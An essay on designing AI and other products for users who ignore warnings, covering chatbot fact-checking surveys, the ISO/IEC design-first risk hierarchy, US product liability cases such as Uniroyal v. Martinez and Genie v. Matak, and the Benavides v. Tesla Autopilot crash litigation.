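# Designing AI products for users who will not follow the instructions

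## Warnings, safer design and foreseeable misuse

Almost every AI product comes with written instructions, including warnings, manuals, disclaimers, on-screen reminders and the provider's usage policy, which sets out who may use the product and for what. Some users will not follow them, and the maker usually knows it. Safety engineering and product liability law have dealt with this problem in other products for decades. In both fields, the question is how far a maker must change the product itself and how far it may rely on instructions.

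OpenAI, for example, tells ChatGPT users to check the chatbot's answers. Under its *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users, they must evaluate an answer for accuracy before using or sharing it. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* advises users to treat the answer as a first draft, check important information, and not mistake confidence for reliability.

Many people don't routinely check what chatbots tell them. *AI chatbots* (2026), from the security software company F-Secure, reports a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and Britain. Of the chatbot users, 89.5% said that checking was fully or mostly their own job, but only 29.9% said they check regularly, while 34.6% check sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) found slightly more checking in a US survey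 from May 2025. Of 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% reported doing it at least sometimes and 24% rarely or not at all. One respondent explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

These are self-reports, and people may well overstate how often they check things. But even if the answers are accurate, a chatbot company can conclude that roughly a quarter to a third of users mostly don't check.

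### What counts as misuse

Where misuse begins depends partly on what the maker writes. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for committees that draft safety standards, defines intended use as use in accordance with the information that comes with the product. Taken alone, this definition would let a manufacturer narrow the intended use by adding restrictions to its terms. OpenAI tells users not to rely on output as a sole source of truth, so by this definition a person who asks ChatGPT a factual question and simply believes the answer has gone outside the intended use.

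The ISO and IEC guide defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". This includes the behaviour of children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Under the guide, designers should take predictable behaviour into account even when suppliers feel that customers keep using the product wrongly.

Foreseeable misuse does not include abuse that no reasonable maker would expect. Forwarding a chatbot's medical answer to a relative without checking it is foreseeable misuse, but wiring the chatbot to the controls of a home-built crane probably isn't, at least until a few other people have done the same. What counts as foreseeable depends on what the maker knows. ISO/IEC tie predictability to the collective experience of users, and a company that can study how millions of people use its chatbot has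 a lot of that experience to draw on.

A use can be foreseeable regardless of the user's intent. Noncompliance covers any use that departs from the written instructions, whether from ignorance, habit, convenience or intent. Distinguishing overreliance from deliberate rule-breaking is useful.

Overreliance is trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. Researchers typically define it as accepting incorrect output, or delegating a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. The example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) is a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Such a user means no harm and may not notice breaking any rule. Other users may knowingly break a rule, such as a twelve-year-old who claims to be thirteen, OpenAI's minimum age, or an adult who works around a safety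 filter, which OpenAI's terms forbid. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction when sorting AI incidents. It doesn't count scams and other malicious uses as overreliance, or system errors in which nobody trusted the system too much.

Forgetting an instruction and knowingly ignoring it need different remedies. A reminder can help a doctor who has forgotten that the system makes mistakes, but it does little for a twelve-year-old who already knows the age limit. Much real behaviour falls somewhere between the two. Many people in F-Secure's survey, for example, accept that checking is their job but don't do it.

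Skipping a check is also not always overreliance. If a system nearly always gets pasta recipes right, a cook who doesn't verify one breaks the terms of use but is behaving sensibly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) pairs overreliance with under-reliance, the rejection of correct advice. A user who double-checked everything would lose much of the time the product was meant to save. The surveys therefore measure noncompliance, and the share of users whose overreliance could hurt someone is presumably smaller.

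People sometimes skip the check where it isn't safe to. Of the users F-Secure asked, 47.3% said they don't question a response further if it sounds right, but a fluent system can sound right when it is wrong. Kelley and colleagues raise the same worry about people who check only when something looks suspicious, because such people will miss the errors that are hard to spot.

### Why engineers put information last

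Safety engineers' standard answer to users who don't follow instructions is the design-first order, an ISO/IEC ranking of the ways to reduce a risk. A car with partial automation (SAE Level 2) shows how the ranking works. The car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. The obvious hazard is a driver who stops watching the road.

1. Inherently safe design comes first. The maker removes the hazard, or shrinks it, by changing the product. It might build the feature so that it switches on only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads and conditions its engineers designed it for.
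2. Guards and protective devices come next, for whatever hazard is left. Driver monitoring is one: sensors and software that check whether the driver is attentive, and respond if not.
3. Information for users comes last. This is the manual, and the message on the screen telling the driver to pay attention.

Some risk usually survives all three, and engineers call it the residual risk.

The order carries over loosely to chatbots. OpenAI turns on web search by default so that ChatGPT can look things up and cite them, a product change that can make some errors less likely. A guard might be friction, a deliberate extra step that makes careless use harder, such as a delay or a required check before the user can export a document. The small print about possible mistakes is information. It is debatable whether a box that the user has to tick is a guard or just a more forceful warning.

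The ranking is based mostly on experience. According to ISO/IEC, measures built into a product tend to keep working, whereas guards can fail, people can defeat them, and people may not follow information. Under the guide, makers therefore may not use information in place of design measures or guards they could have used. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard for machine designers, likewise puts measures taken at the design stage ahead of those left to the user. The standard assumes that a hazard on a machine will sooner or later lead to harm if nobody takes protective measures. These documents are standards and guidance, but European law has since made a version of the ranking binding for some products.

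Information is the weak option because a warning can fail at several steps. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, describe a model in which a message has to pass through the receiver's attention, comprehension, attitudes and beliefs, and motivation before it affects behaviour. In practice, the user has to notice the warning, read it, understand it, believe it and act on it. Suppose nine in ten of the people who reach each of those five steps get through it. Then about four users in ten don't comply (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 do), even though no single step has a high failure rate.

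Many people seem to understand why they should check a chatbot's answers but have trouble doing so. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 70% of respondents already said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, so telling them again adds little. When F-Secure asked what stops people from checking, 37.5% named the lack of a reliable source to check against, and 15.4% said they don't know how. Clearer instructions could help people who don't know how to check, but not those who have no reliable source.

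The user has to heed the warning again with every answer. The more often people see a warning, the less likely they are to notice it, an effect that Wogalter and colleagues call habituation, and a notice beneath every chatbot reply is very likely to cause it. Kelley and colleagues advise companies against vague, repeated notices of this kind. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that some readers take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

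A polished answer may also weaken users' motivation to check it. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* compares 1,209 conversations in which its chatbot Claude produced an artifact (a piece of finished work) with 8,621 in which it did not. Users checked facts 3.7 percentage points less often when there was an artifact. The gap is small and only a correlation, and people may check finished work outside the chat, where Anthropic can't see them do it. Less checking would still be a concern, because people are likely to pass finished work on to someone else.

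Safer design is not always the right answer. ISO and IEC require guards where safer design cannot "reasonably" deal with the hazard, and they count cost and suitability for purpose among the factors that determine how much risk is tolerable. Refusing every medical question would stop a chatbot from giving wrong medical answers, but it would also stop it from giving right ones.

### What the law calls a defect

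Engineers apply the design-first order before anyone gets hurt. American product liability law, which applies when an injured person sues, also separates design from information. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential statement of the law by judges, lawyers and scholars, treats flaws in design and in information as separate categories of defect, alongside manufacturing defects, where a single unit was made incorrectly.

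A design defect is a flaw in the product's plan, shared by every unit, that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. Failure to warn is a separate ground of liability that applies when the instructions or warnings were missing or inadequate.

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, they consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary user would expect in intended or foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, they weigh the product's risks against its benefits and consider whether a reasonable alternative design was feasible and would have reduced foreseeable harm at acceptable cost. The tests can give different results. For example, a product with an obvious danger may meet ordinary expectations but fail the risk-utility test because an inexpensive guard would have prevented the injury. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or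 Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook, notes that it is disputed whether injured people should have to prove that a better design existed.

### An invented example

Weighing risks against benefits sounds vague until there are numbers in it. The numbers here are made up. The expected harm from people breaking a rule is

number of uses × share of uses that disregard the rule × chance of harm in each of those uses.

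Suppose 1,000,000 people each use an AI product once. The screen shows an instruction, 30% of users disregard it, and each time someone does, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person gets hurt. The expected number of people harmed is 1,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.0001 = 30.

The company writes a better warning, and the share of users who disregard it falls by a third, to 20%. Now 20 people get hurt. That is a pretty impressive result for a warning, which takes everyone else a moment to read.

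Alternatively, the company keeps the old warning and changes the design to block 90% of the original 300,000 noncompliant uses. The remaining 30,000 harm 3 people. To match that by changing only the warning, the company would have to reduce the rate at which users disregard it to 3%.

But the block will sometimes stop people who are following the rule. If it stops 2% of the 700,000 compliant uses, 14,000 people will be wrongly blocked. Compared with the old warning, the design spares 27 people, or one for roughly every 520 wrongly blocked users. Compared with the better warning, which was also available, it spares only 17 more people, or one for every 820 or more wrongly blocked users.

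Whether this is a good trade also depends on how bad the harm is and how much a wrong block disrupts users, neither of which is in the formula. If the harm is a death and the block is a ten-second delay, the 14,000 careful users lose about 39 hours between them, and leaving the block out would be hard to defend. If the harm is an embarrassing mistake in an email and the block locks people out of their accounts for a week, the warning looks much better. The formula also holds only if people put up with the block. Some will look for a way around it, and others may move to a product without one.

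These burdens also fall on different people. The 3 or 20 or 30 who get hurt may have ignored the instruction themselves, or they may be pedestrians or patients who never saw it. The 14,000 followed the rule. The company pays for the engineering and loses some customers if the product becomes irritating. Someone has to decide who should bear which burden, and when a warning is enough from a maker that could have built the block.

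## The exploding tire and the misused lift: when an ignored warning protects the manufacturer

In 1990 Roberto Martinez was putting a truck tire on a wheel when the tire exploded and the wheel hit him in the head. The tire was made for 16-inch rims, but this rim measured 16.5 inches. The manufacturer, Uniroyal Goodrich, had put a red and yellow label on the tire, with a picture of an exploding tire throwing a worker into the air. Goodrich warned users on the label never to mount the tire on a 16.5-inch rim, inflate it on the floor, or lean over it while inflating it. Martinez did all three, but when he sued Goodrich, a jury put the entire blame on the company.

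In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a majority of the Texas Supreme Court let Martinez keep his damages. The case is an unusually clear test of how much an ignored warning protects a manufacturer, because Martinez never claimed that the warning was inadequate. In the court's hearing transcript, *Uniroyal v. Martinez* (1996), his own lawyer calls it "a nice warning".

Martinez thought the tire and rim matched. He had just taken a 16-inch tire off what he believed was the same rim, so he assumed the rim was 16 inches too, and dirt covered the wheel. His lawyer brought both sizes of rim to the hearing and told the justices that anyone who put them side by side would guess wrong about which was which. A warning about 16.5-inch rims doesn't help a person who thinks he has a 16-inch one. The warning against leaning over the tire would have helped him, but he and a co-worker testified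 that everyone in their shop leaned over tires while inflating them.

The dispute was about the bead, a ring of steel wire inside the edge of the tire that holds it to the rim. Air pressure normally pushes the bead onto its seat, but a 16-inch bead can't reach the seat on a 16.5-inch rim, so the pressure rises until the wire breaks. Goodrich used a "tape" bead, made of flat layers of wire with a weak point at the splice where the ends meet. Martinez's expert proposed a bead made from a thicker single wire, wound by computer, with no splice. Goodrich's own expert testified that on a mismatched rim a tape bead may break at 60 pounds per square inch, while a single-strand bead would not break below 130.

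Competitors already used the stronger bead. Goodyear had put it in some truck tires in 1977, and General Tire had put it in tires of Martinez's type in 1982. Goodrich adopted it for another type of truck tire in 1991, a year after it made the tire that hurt Martinez. The misuse was also foreseeable, because Goodrich had known about it for a long time. In 1976 one of the two companies that later merged into Goodrich blew up a mismatched tire in a test to produce evidence for lawsuits. By the time of the trial, Goodrich had faced 34 other suits over mismatches.

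### Comment j and comment l

Goodrich argued that a tire isn't defective if it is safe for people who follow the label. The company took this rule from the American Law Institute's Second Restatement of Torts. Restatements summarize judge-made law and bind nobody until a court or legislature adopts them. Section 402A of the Second Restatement (1965) makes sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if they were as careful as possible. The vast majority of states adopted that section, according to Silverglate's *The Restatement (Third) of Torts*.

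Under comment j, one of the Institute's explanatory comments on the section, a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". A product that is safe for those who heed the warning is not defective, so Goodrich wins if the comment is right.

The Institute abandoned this position in its Third Restatement, completed in 1997. Under comment l (the letter) to section 2, a maker must adopt a safer design when it can reasonably design a risk out and a warning would leave a "significant residuum" of that risk. If no reasonable alternative design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough. The drafters preferred safer design for much the same reasons as the safety engineers who rank information last. Their example is a garbage truck that has no guard on its compactor but has a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. A worker who slips while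 jumping onto the back step can still sue over the missing guard, because a warning can't stop him from losing his balance.

Five of the nine Texas justices sided with comment l. They held that a jury may count a good warning in the maker's favor, along with the size of the risk and the costs of the alternative, but that the warning alone doesn't decide the case. They also held that a maker isn't automatically liable because it could have chosen a safer design. The jury has to weigh the warning and the safer design together, and here it had enough evidence to find a defect. A Goodrich engineer agreed, when questioned by Martinez's lawyer, that design matters more than warnings because people may miss a warning but will always encounter the design.

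Justice Nathan Hecht, writing for the four dissenters on the Texas Supreme Court, also rejected comment j. He thought it was human nature to disregard instructions. But he stressed the word "significant" in comment l, and saw no significant risk remaining once the tire had its label. Martinez had changed about a thousand tires and admitted he knew not to lean over one. The record contained only one other injury claim involving a mismatched tire with a similar label. A stronger bead would only raise the pressure at which the tire burst, while the wheel's makers could have shaped it so that a 16-inch tire wouldn't go on, or stamped the size where a mechanic would see it.

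The low number of claims is a good point, though Hecht conceded that it might mean the labels were new or rare rather than effective. The argument about the bead is weaker, because a bead that can break can still be worth having. Two of Goodrich's own witnesses said they would prefer a single-strand bead in a tire that a loved one was inflating.

Goodrich had two better objections to the redesign. Its lawyer compared the tire to a meat slicer whose guard is held on by two bolts. Four bolts would stop a few more people from removing the guard, he argued, but the slicer is already safe with two, and someone could always propose another bolt. He also predicted that a mismatched tire that survived inflation would fall apart on the road, perhaps in front of a school bus. That would have been a serious drawback, but neither Goodrich witness could name anyone hurt by such a failure.

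### Where comment j survives

States still differ. Maryland courts follow comment j, at least when a user does something more deliberate than lose concentration. In *Hood v. Ryobi America Corporation* (Wilkinson, 1999), a federal appeals court applied Maryland law to an injury Wilson Hood suffered while using a new miter saw. The blade guards kept him from cutting through a four-inch piece of wood, so he unscrewed them. He kept working without them for about twenty minutes, until the blade flew off, partly amputated his thumb and cut his leg. The saw and its manual carried at least seven warnings against using it without the guards. Hood had read most of them, but he thought the guards only kept fingers and clothing away from the blade.

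Hood argued that Ryobi should have expected some people to remove the guards. He was probably right about the facts, since another customer had sued Ryobi over a similar accident in the 1980s. But Wilkinson held that Maryland law imposes no duty to predict that people will violate clear and simple safety warnings. This limits what the law treats as foreseeable, whatever the company knew. Wilkinson did accept that everyone's attention lapses, and that a maker can't excuse a missing safeguard by warning against carelessness. Maryland's courts had already let a claim go ahead against a seller whose saws had no blade guard, only vague advice to keep hands out of the way. That case differed from Hood's because Ryobi had supplied the guards and Hood removed them.

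South Carolina's position is unsettled. Its legislature adopted section 402A and its comments, including comment j, in the 1970s. In 2010 the state's supreme court made the risk-utility test the only test for design defects, drawing on the Third Restatement. Moore and Lewis (2021), in *Remove Child Before Washing*, point out that the statute and the ruling are inconsistent. In *Near v. Enerco Group, Inc*, a federal appeals court has asked the state's supreme court whether an adequate warning rules out a design claim. The case concerns a man who died after a portable propane heater allegedly set his clothes on fire. The manual told users to keep clothing at least 30 inches from the front of the heater, but he and his nephew had been standing near it to get warm.

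### The lift that a church moved every week

Seventeen years after *Martinez*, Hecht, by then chief justice, wrote for a six-to-three majority in *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak*. The opinion describes a lift that raises one worker up to 40 feet. It weighs about 1,000 pounds and fits through an ordinary doorway. Its narrow base would tip over without four outriggers, legs that extend diagonally and press on the floor through adjustable jacks. The platform won't rise until all four are in place, but the lift keeps working if someone loosens a jack once the platform is up. A sign at eye level warned that moving the machine with the platform raised would tip it over and cause death or serious injury.

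Walter Matak was running cable through the ceiling of a church in Beaumont, Texas. At first he and his supervisor lowered the lift's platform before each move, as the instructions required. Then a church employee, John Adams, suggested saving time by leaving Matak up there, raising the jacks slightly and rolling the lift along. Adams said the church staff did it all the time. Matak was at the full 40 feet when the two men on the ground loosened the jacks. The lift fell over, and Matak died.

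The jury found a design defect. Matak's side had put forward four alternative designs, and Hecht found something wrong with each of them.

| Alternative design | How it would work | Hecht's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic descent | Loosening an outrigger sets off an alarm and lowers the platform by a foot per second | The platform might not get low enough in time, and the sudden movement could endanger a worker near live wires |
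| Powered outriggers | The legs deploy automatically, as on some mobile lifts | They would make the lift bulkier, and users could still loosen the jacks by hand |
| Chain and padlock | The worker on the platform holds the key to the jacks | The worker could leave the key below or throw it down |
| Blocks instead of two wheels | Users have to tilt the machine to roll it | Every legitimate move becomes harder |

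Even so, Hecht accepted that there was slight evidence of a safer alternative. Genie won because Hecht found no evidence that the lift was unreasonably dangerous. The company had sold more than 100,000 lifts in the series, and people had used them millions of times. The plaintiffs presented evidence of three similar accidents, none of which was known to involve a fully raised platform. The danger was also obvious. Anyone could see that a man 40 feet up would fall if the lift's legs came off the floor, whereas Martinez could follow the rule about rim sizes as he understood it and still be wrong.

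In *Genie Industries, Inc. v. Matak (Dissenting)*, Boyd wrote that he would probably have voted for Genie as a juror, but he objected that the justices had replaced the jury's judgment with their own. The jury had heard that the church staff used the lift nearly every week, and that Adams had someone move it with him on the platform every time he used it, although he had seen the warning. The church's IT director called the practice fairly common. An expert testified that people throughout the industry used these lifts without the outriggers in place, and that dealers rented them to amateurs who didn't read the manual.

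The two opinions differ mainly in what they count as the misuse. Hecht counted attempts to move a lift with the platform fully raised, and put the chance at one in millions. He conceded that users would likely ignore the manual and move the lift with someone partway up. Boyd counted all moves with someone on the platform, because that habit killed Matak. Adams usually rode at 10 or 12 feet, a height he felt he could jump from. On the day of the accident he was in a hurry, saw the supervisor already loosening a jack, and knelt to do the same without looking up.

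Boyd's account of the accident is more convincing. People who break a rule every week without getting hurt learn that the rule doesn't matter much, and eventually someone breaks it in a situation where it does. Hecht's count leaves out the harmless violations that taught Adams to break the rule. But the plaintiffs' alternatives were poor compared with the bead, which several tire companies had been selling for years.

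### A better warning that nobody would have read

Hecht had also written the majority opinion in an earlier case, *GMC v. Saenz on Behalf of Saenz* (1994), which the manufacturer won even though its warning was inadequate. A later owner of a General Motors truck had added a 2,000-gallon water tank, and with the tank full, the truck far exceeded its maximum safe weight. GM had stamped the limit on a plate in the driver's doorway and warned against overloading in the manual. Nobody at either company that owned the truck after the tank was added had checked the plate or the manual. A rear tire blew out on the highway, and the truck overturned, killing both men in it.

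This was a failure-to-warn claim, so the families had to show that a better warning would have prevented the accident. Texas courts presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, unless the maker offers evidence to the contrary. Hecht refused to apply the presumption to people who had ignored a warning that would have saved them. GM could always have made the warning bigger, he wrote, but the more warnings a maker prints in one place, the less likely users are to notice any of them.

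Justice Doggett, dissenting, replied that people may have ignored the warning because it was so poor. Hecht had compared users to a horse that won't drink when led to water, but Doggett thought they were more like a horse that was never led to water and then was blamed for being thirsty. The doorplate mentioned only a voided warranty, and the owner of the company that added the tank testified that he would have chosen a smaller tank if he had known the limit.

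Evidence that users ignore instructions therefore has opposite effects in the two kinds of claim. It helped GM, because nobody would have read the improved warning. But when a plaintiff attacks the design, it shows that the maker couldn't rely on the warning to control the risk. Hecht mentioned in *Saenz* that people quite commonly fail to follow basic instructions, and four years later the majority in *Martinez* quoted the remark against Goodrich.

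### What tips the balance

In Texas, misuse is one factor a jury weighs in a design claim and doesn't automatically defeat it. Its weight depends first on how often the misuse happens and what the maker knows about it. Judges mostly have to estimate how common misuse is from accident reports, since the maker of a saw can't see how its customers use it. Those reports leave out people who broke the rule without having an accident. A company whose product records how people use it can count violations directly, which matters when lawyers apply the doctrine to driver assistance, as in Benavides v. Tesla, or to chatbots, as in Raine v. OpenAI.

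An obvious danger generally helps the manufacturer, because people tend to avoid dangers they can see. It isn't a complete defense in Texas, where courts have held that an apparent defect can still be a defect. The severity of the harm counts against the manufacturer. Boyd cites an earlier Texas case about a cigarette lighter without a child-resistant mechanism. Few of the lighters sold will hurt a child, but the injury can be terrible when one does, and the court held that the rarity of accidents did not exempt lighters from the risk-utility test. It held that the risk to weigh was that adults would let a lighter get into a child's hands.

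The plaintiff also needs a feasible alternative design, and it can't simply move the danger somewhere else or make the product worse for everyone who uses it properly. In one case Hecht cites, a front-end loader had a removable frame to protect the driver in a rollover. A permanent frame would have prevented serious injuries but ruled out some of the jobs people bought the loader to do, and the manufacturer won. In another, a driver fell off the narrow top rail of a trailer. A wider rail would have added cost and weight and tempted more people to climb up and stand on it.

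### Dividing the blame

A jury can find both that the product was defective and that the user was careless. Under comparative fault, the jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, and the court reduces the injured person's damages by that person's share. In many states, including Texas, a person who is more than half to blame recovers nothing.

In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Milburn* (Lehrmann, 2024), a Texas case, Sarah Milburn was riding in the back of an Uber, a Honda minivan whose middle seat belt had a detachable anchor that nobody had attached. She buckled the belt across her chest but not her lap, and a crash left her quadriplegic. Honda had put warnings in the owner's manual and on the belt. Milburn's lawyers asked 53 people to put on the same belt with the anchor detached, and 50 of them did it wrong.

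The jury set the damages at about $37 million and assigned 63% of the responsibility to Honda, 32% to the Uber driver and 5% to Milburn. Her share reduced her award by about $1.85 million. Because Honda's share was over half, Texas law made it liable for all of the remainder, minus a credit for the other defendants' settlements. With interest, the judgment came to just under $26 million.

Honda paid none of it. In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Milburn*, Lehrmann and the majority held that the belt met the applicable federal safety standards. In Texas, meeting those standards creates a presumption that the maker isn't liable, and the majority held that Milburn hadn't overcome it. Devine objected that the legislature had left that question to juries.

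A jury's division of fault matters only if the claim survives. The jury in *Matak* assigned 55% to Genie, 20% each to the church and Matak's employer, and 5% to Matak. Once the court decided that the lift wasn't defective, Genie's share became zero. In *Martinez* the jury assigned Martinez no fault, which Hecht found hard to believe because Martinez had admitted that he knew better. The majority thought reasonable people could disagree, given the customs of the shop and the missing safety equipment. Assigning Martinez 20% or 30% would arguably have been fairer, and it would still have given Goodrich a reason to change the bead.

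### Whether makers become insurers

Manufacturers often object that liability for misuse turns them into insurers of everyone who ignores a label. Hecht similarly argued in his *Martinez* dissent that if Goodrich pays careless users, it will raise its prices, and careful users will pay for the careless ones. Ausness adds in *Danger Is My Business* that people have an interest in being free to buy cheaper, riskier or more convenient products, and cites child-proof caps as an example of inconvenient safety. He also quotes the Third Restatement, whose drafters thought society gains nothing from products that are "excessively safe".

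But a manufacturer in a design case, unlike an insurer, doesn't have to pay for every loss. Someone hurt by a tire has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed and that leaving it out made the tire unreasonably dangerous. Goodrich lost because it kept using a bead that its competitors had replaced. The majority also insisted that the benefits of a new design must outweigh its drawbacks, including any loss of usefulness, so the law already has a check on excessive safety.

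The complaint about subsidies also assumes that careful and careless users are different people. Martinez was trying to match the tire to the rim. The church's worship minister, who also used the lift, testified that he was a careful person and had never read the manual. Most users are probably careful about some things and not others, and they all benefit from a stronger bead.

The objection is stronger in Hood's case. He wanted Ryobi to design a saw that worked equally well with the guards off. That design would have protected him from the flying blade, but it might also have encouraged more people to remove the guards.

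## Benavides v. Tesla: a driver whose misuse the car had recorded

On the night of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, along Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down to get it. The road ended at a T-intersection with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people on foot, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

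Neither of them had bought the car, read its manual or accepted its terms. Angulo and the estate of Benavides sued Tesla. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes the evidence. In it, Judge Beth Bloom decided which of their claims a jury should hear. A judge at that stage reads disputed evidence in the plaintiffs' favor, so the order shows what a jury could reasonably find, but the two sides agreed on most of the basic facts.

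### Twenty-three strikeouts

Autopilot combined adaptive cruise control, which manages the car's speed, with Autosteer, which keeps it in its lane. The owner's manual limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, and told drivers not to use it where cyclists or pedestrians might be present. Card Sound Road had both, along with cross traffic and sharp curves, but Autosteer still switched on there. The cruise control capped the car's speed at 45 mph on that road, unlike on a highway, so Tesla's software could already tell the two apart.

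The car checked that drivers were paying attention by measuring the turning force of their hands on the steering wheel. If it didn't detect a driver's hands, it gave a series of warnings, and after three warnings a "strikeout" shut Autopilot off for the rest of the drive. But a driver could begin a new drive by shifting into park and back.

McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He commuted about 100 miles two or three times a week, so he averaged roughly one strikeout per commute and got a warning about every ten miles. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and turn Autopilot back on. On average he was using it again after two and a half minutes. On the day of the crash he had already struck out once, and one more chime would have caused a second strikeout.

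Tesla recorded all of this, but McGee kept the same access as before. Perhaps nobody at the company looked at his record before the crash, but the software that counted the strikeouts could have locked him out for longer without anyone reviewing it. In the engineers' ranking, the lockout was a guard, and it was easier to get around than the guards on Wilson Hood's miter saw, which he had to unscrew.

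McGee admitted responsibility right away, telling the 911 operator that he hadn't been looking. He later testified that he knew Autopilot didn't make the car self-driving, and that stopping for a stop sign was his job. But he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a copilot that would avoid crashes, and that if there was a parked car, "it would stop and not hit it".

These statements are compatible, because someone can accept that a crash would be his fault and still think there won't be one. The messages on Tesla's screen told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be prepared to take over, but not how likely the car was to miss a parked SUV. He misjudged that risk, so he relied on the car too much.

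### Three ways to change the car

Two experts testified for the plaintiffs: Alan Moore, an engineer who reconstructs crashes, and Mary Cummings, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems. They argued for several design changes.

The simplest fix was geofencing, which would have made Autosteer unavailable outside its operational design domain. General Motors already limited its driver-assistance system, Super Cruise, to controlled-access highways. Tesla's cars had GPS data on the class and curvature of the road, and Autosteer already had an "unavailable" state. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have restricted the feature and chose not to.

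Tesla replied that Super Cruise needed tighter limits because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. It also cited SAE, the engineering society that defines the levels of automation, whose guidance left the driver of a Level 2 car to decide when to use a feature. These are fair points about what the industry expected in 2019, but they don't show that geofencing was difficult. Tesla also hadn't left every such decision to the driver, since Autopilot would not run with the seatbelt unfastened, a door open or the headlights off.

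Unlike most ways of blocking misuse, an accurate geofence would not stop anyone who was following the rules, since the manual already told drivers not to use Autosteer on these roads. It would take the feature away from drivers who use it there attentively and like it, and there are presumably a lot of them.

The second change was stronger driver monitoring. Moore proposed suspending a driver's use of Autosteer for a week after a strikeout. Tesla objected that nobody could know whether McGee would have been locked out on April 25, because longer suspensions would have changed the timing of all his later strikeouts. Bloom called this argument persuasive but left it for the jury to weigh.

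This argument is less persuasive than it sounds. If McGee had behaved exactly as he did, Autopilot would have been off by the time he reached the intersection, either because he began the drive under a suspension or because he struck out during it, as he really did, and was suspended for a week. Autopilot could have been on only if the threat of a suspension had made him more attentive, which was the point of the proposal. Tesla has since adopted a one-week suspension itself.

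Cummings also criticized the sensor, arguing that a camera trained on McGee's face could have detected that he was looking at the floor. Tesla pointed out that the car had detected his hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds, so an earlier hands-off warning wouldn't have helped him. This supports her argument, because a sensor that checks for hands can't detect where a driver is looking.

The third proposal was that the car should brake, or at least sound an alarm, for obstacles it had detected. The car's recorded video showed that its software had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. No alarm sounded, and the emergency brakes did not engage.

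The emergency braking proposal is probably the weakest of the three, though it looks terrible for Tesla. Tesla said it had designed the braking to respond to a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not to the side of a parked one. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said that tests of the most advanced cars from 2019 showed none could have avoided a crash at McGee's speed. The tests were limited because Tesla's expert ran them with driver assistance switched off, on the theory that McGee had overridden his. Still, neither of the plaintiffs' experts could name a car that would have stopped.

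Braking for more things also has a drawback. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade groups joined, warns that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may run into it. This unneeded braking would endanger drivers who were paying attention.

An alarm would have carried less risk, but it might not have left much time. Cummings's report put the detected stop sign about 61 meters ahead, and in the layout that Tesla's expert rebuilt for the tests, the Tahoe stood roughly 42 meters past the sign. At 62 mph, a car covers those 103 meters in 3.7 seconds. If the software picked up nothing sooner, McGee would have had that long to sit up, understand what he was seeing and brake. Moore testified that a timely alarm would have let McGee avoid the crash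 or at least slow down a lot, and slowing down seems more likely.

### Why the design claim survived

In Florida, plaintiffs can prove a design defect under the consumer-expectations test alone, without showing that a reasonable alternative design existed. This helped Benavides's estate and Angulo, who could argue that an ordinary buyer would have expected a warning or some braking, even if no car on sale in 2019 would have provided it.

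What ordinary buyers expect depends partly on what the company has told them. A Tesla commercial had said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in 2016 that the car would know when it was about to hit something dense, even an alien spaceship, and would know not to hit it. Nobody showed that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's statements, but the test is what an ordinary consumer would expect. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Most drivers understood that it couldn't, but 7% is still a lot of people when a company has sold hundreds of thousands of cars.

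The test concerns how safely people expect a product to perform. The Chamber of Commerce seems to misread it when it objects that ordinary consumers in 2019 did not expect geofencing, cameras that watch the driver, or braking for obstacles beside the road. People who buy a truck tire can expect it to be safe even though hardly any of them have expectations about the wire in its bead.

Tesla had a stronger argument on causation. McGee was speeding, he wasn't looking, and he agreed that nothing had prevented him from stopping. Both of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and drivers without it have run the same stop sign. The strikeout log can't show whether Autopilot made him less attentive, because it counted his inattention only while Autopilot was on.

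Bloom held that Tesla's design had to be a substantial cause of the crash, but not the only or main one. She accepted Moore's reasoning that McGee would probably have paid more attention if he had been steering the car himself. Without lane-keeping, a driver who looks at the floor for long will drift out of his lane, and most drivers know it. This doesn't prove that McGee would have left the phone where it was, but a civil jury only has to find it more likely than not that the defect contributed to the crash.

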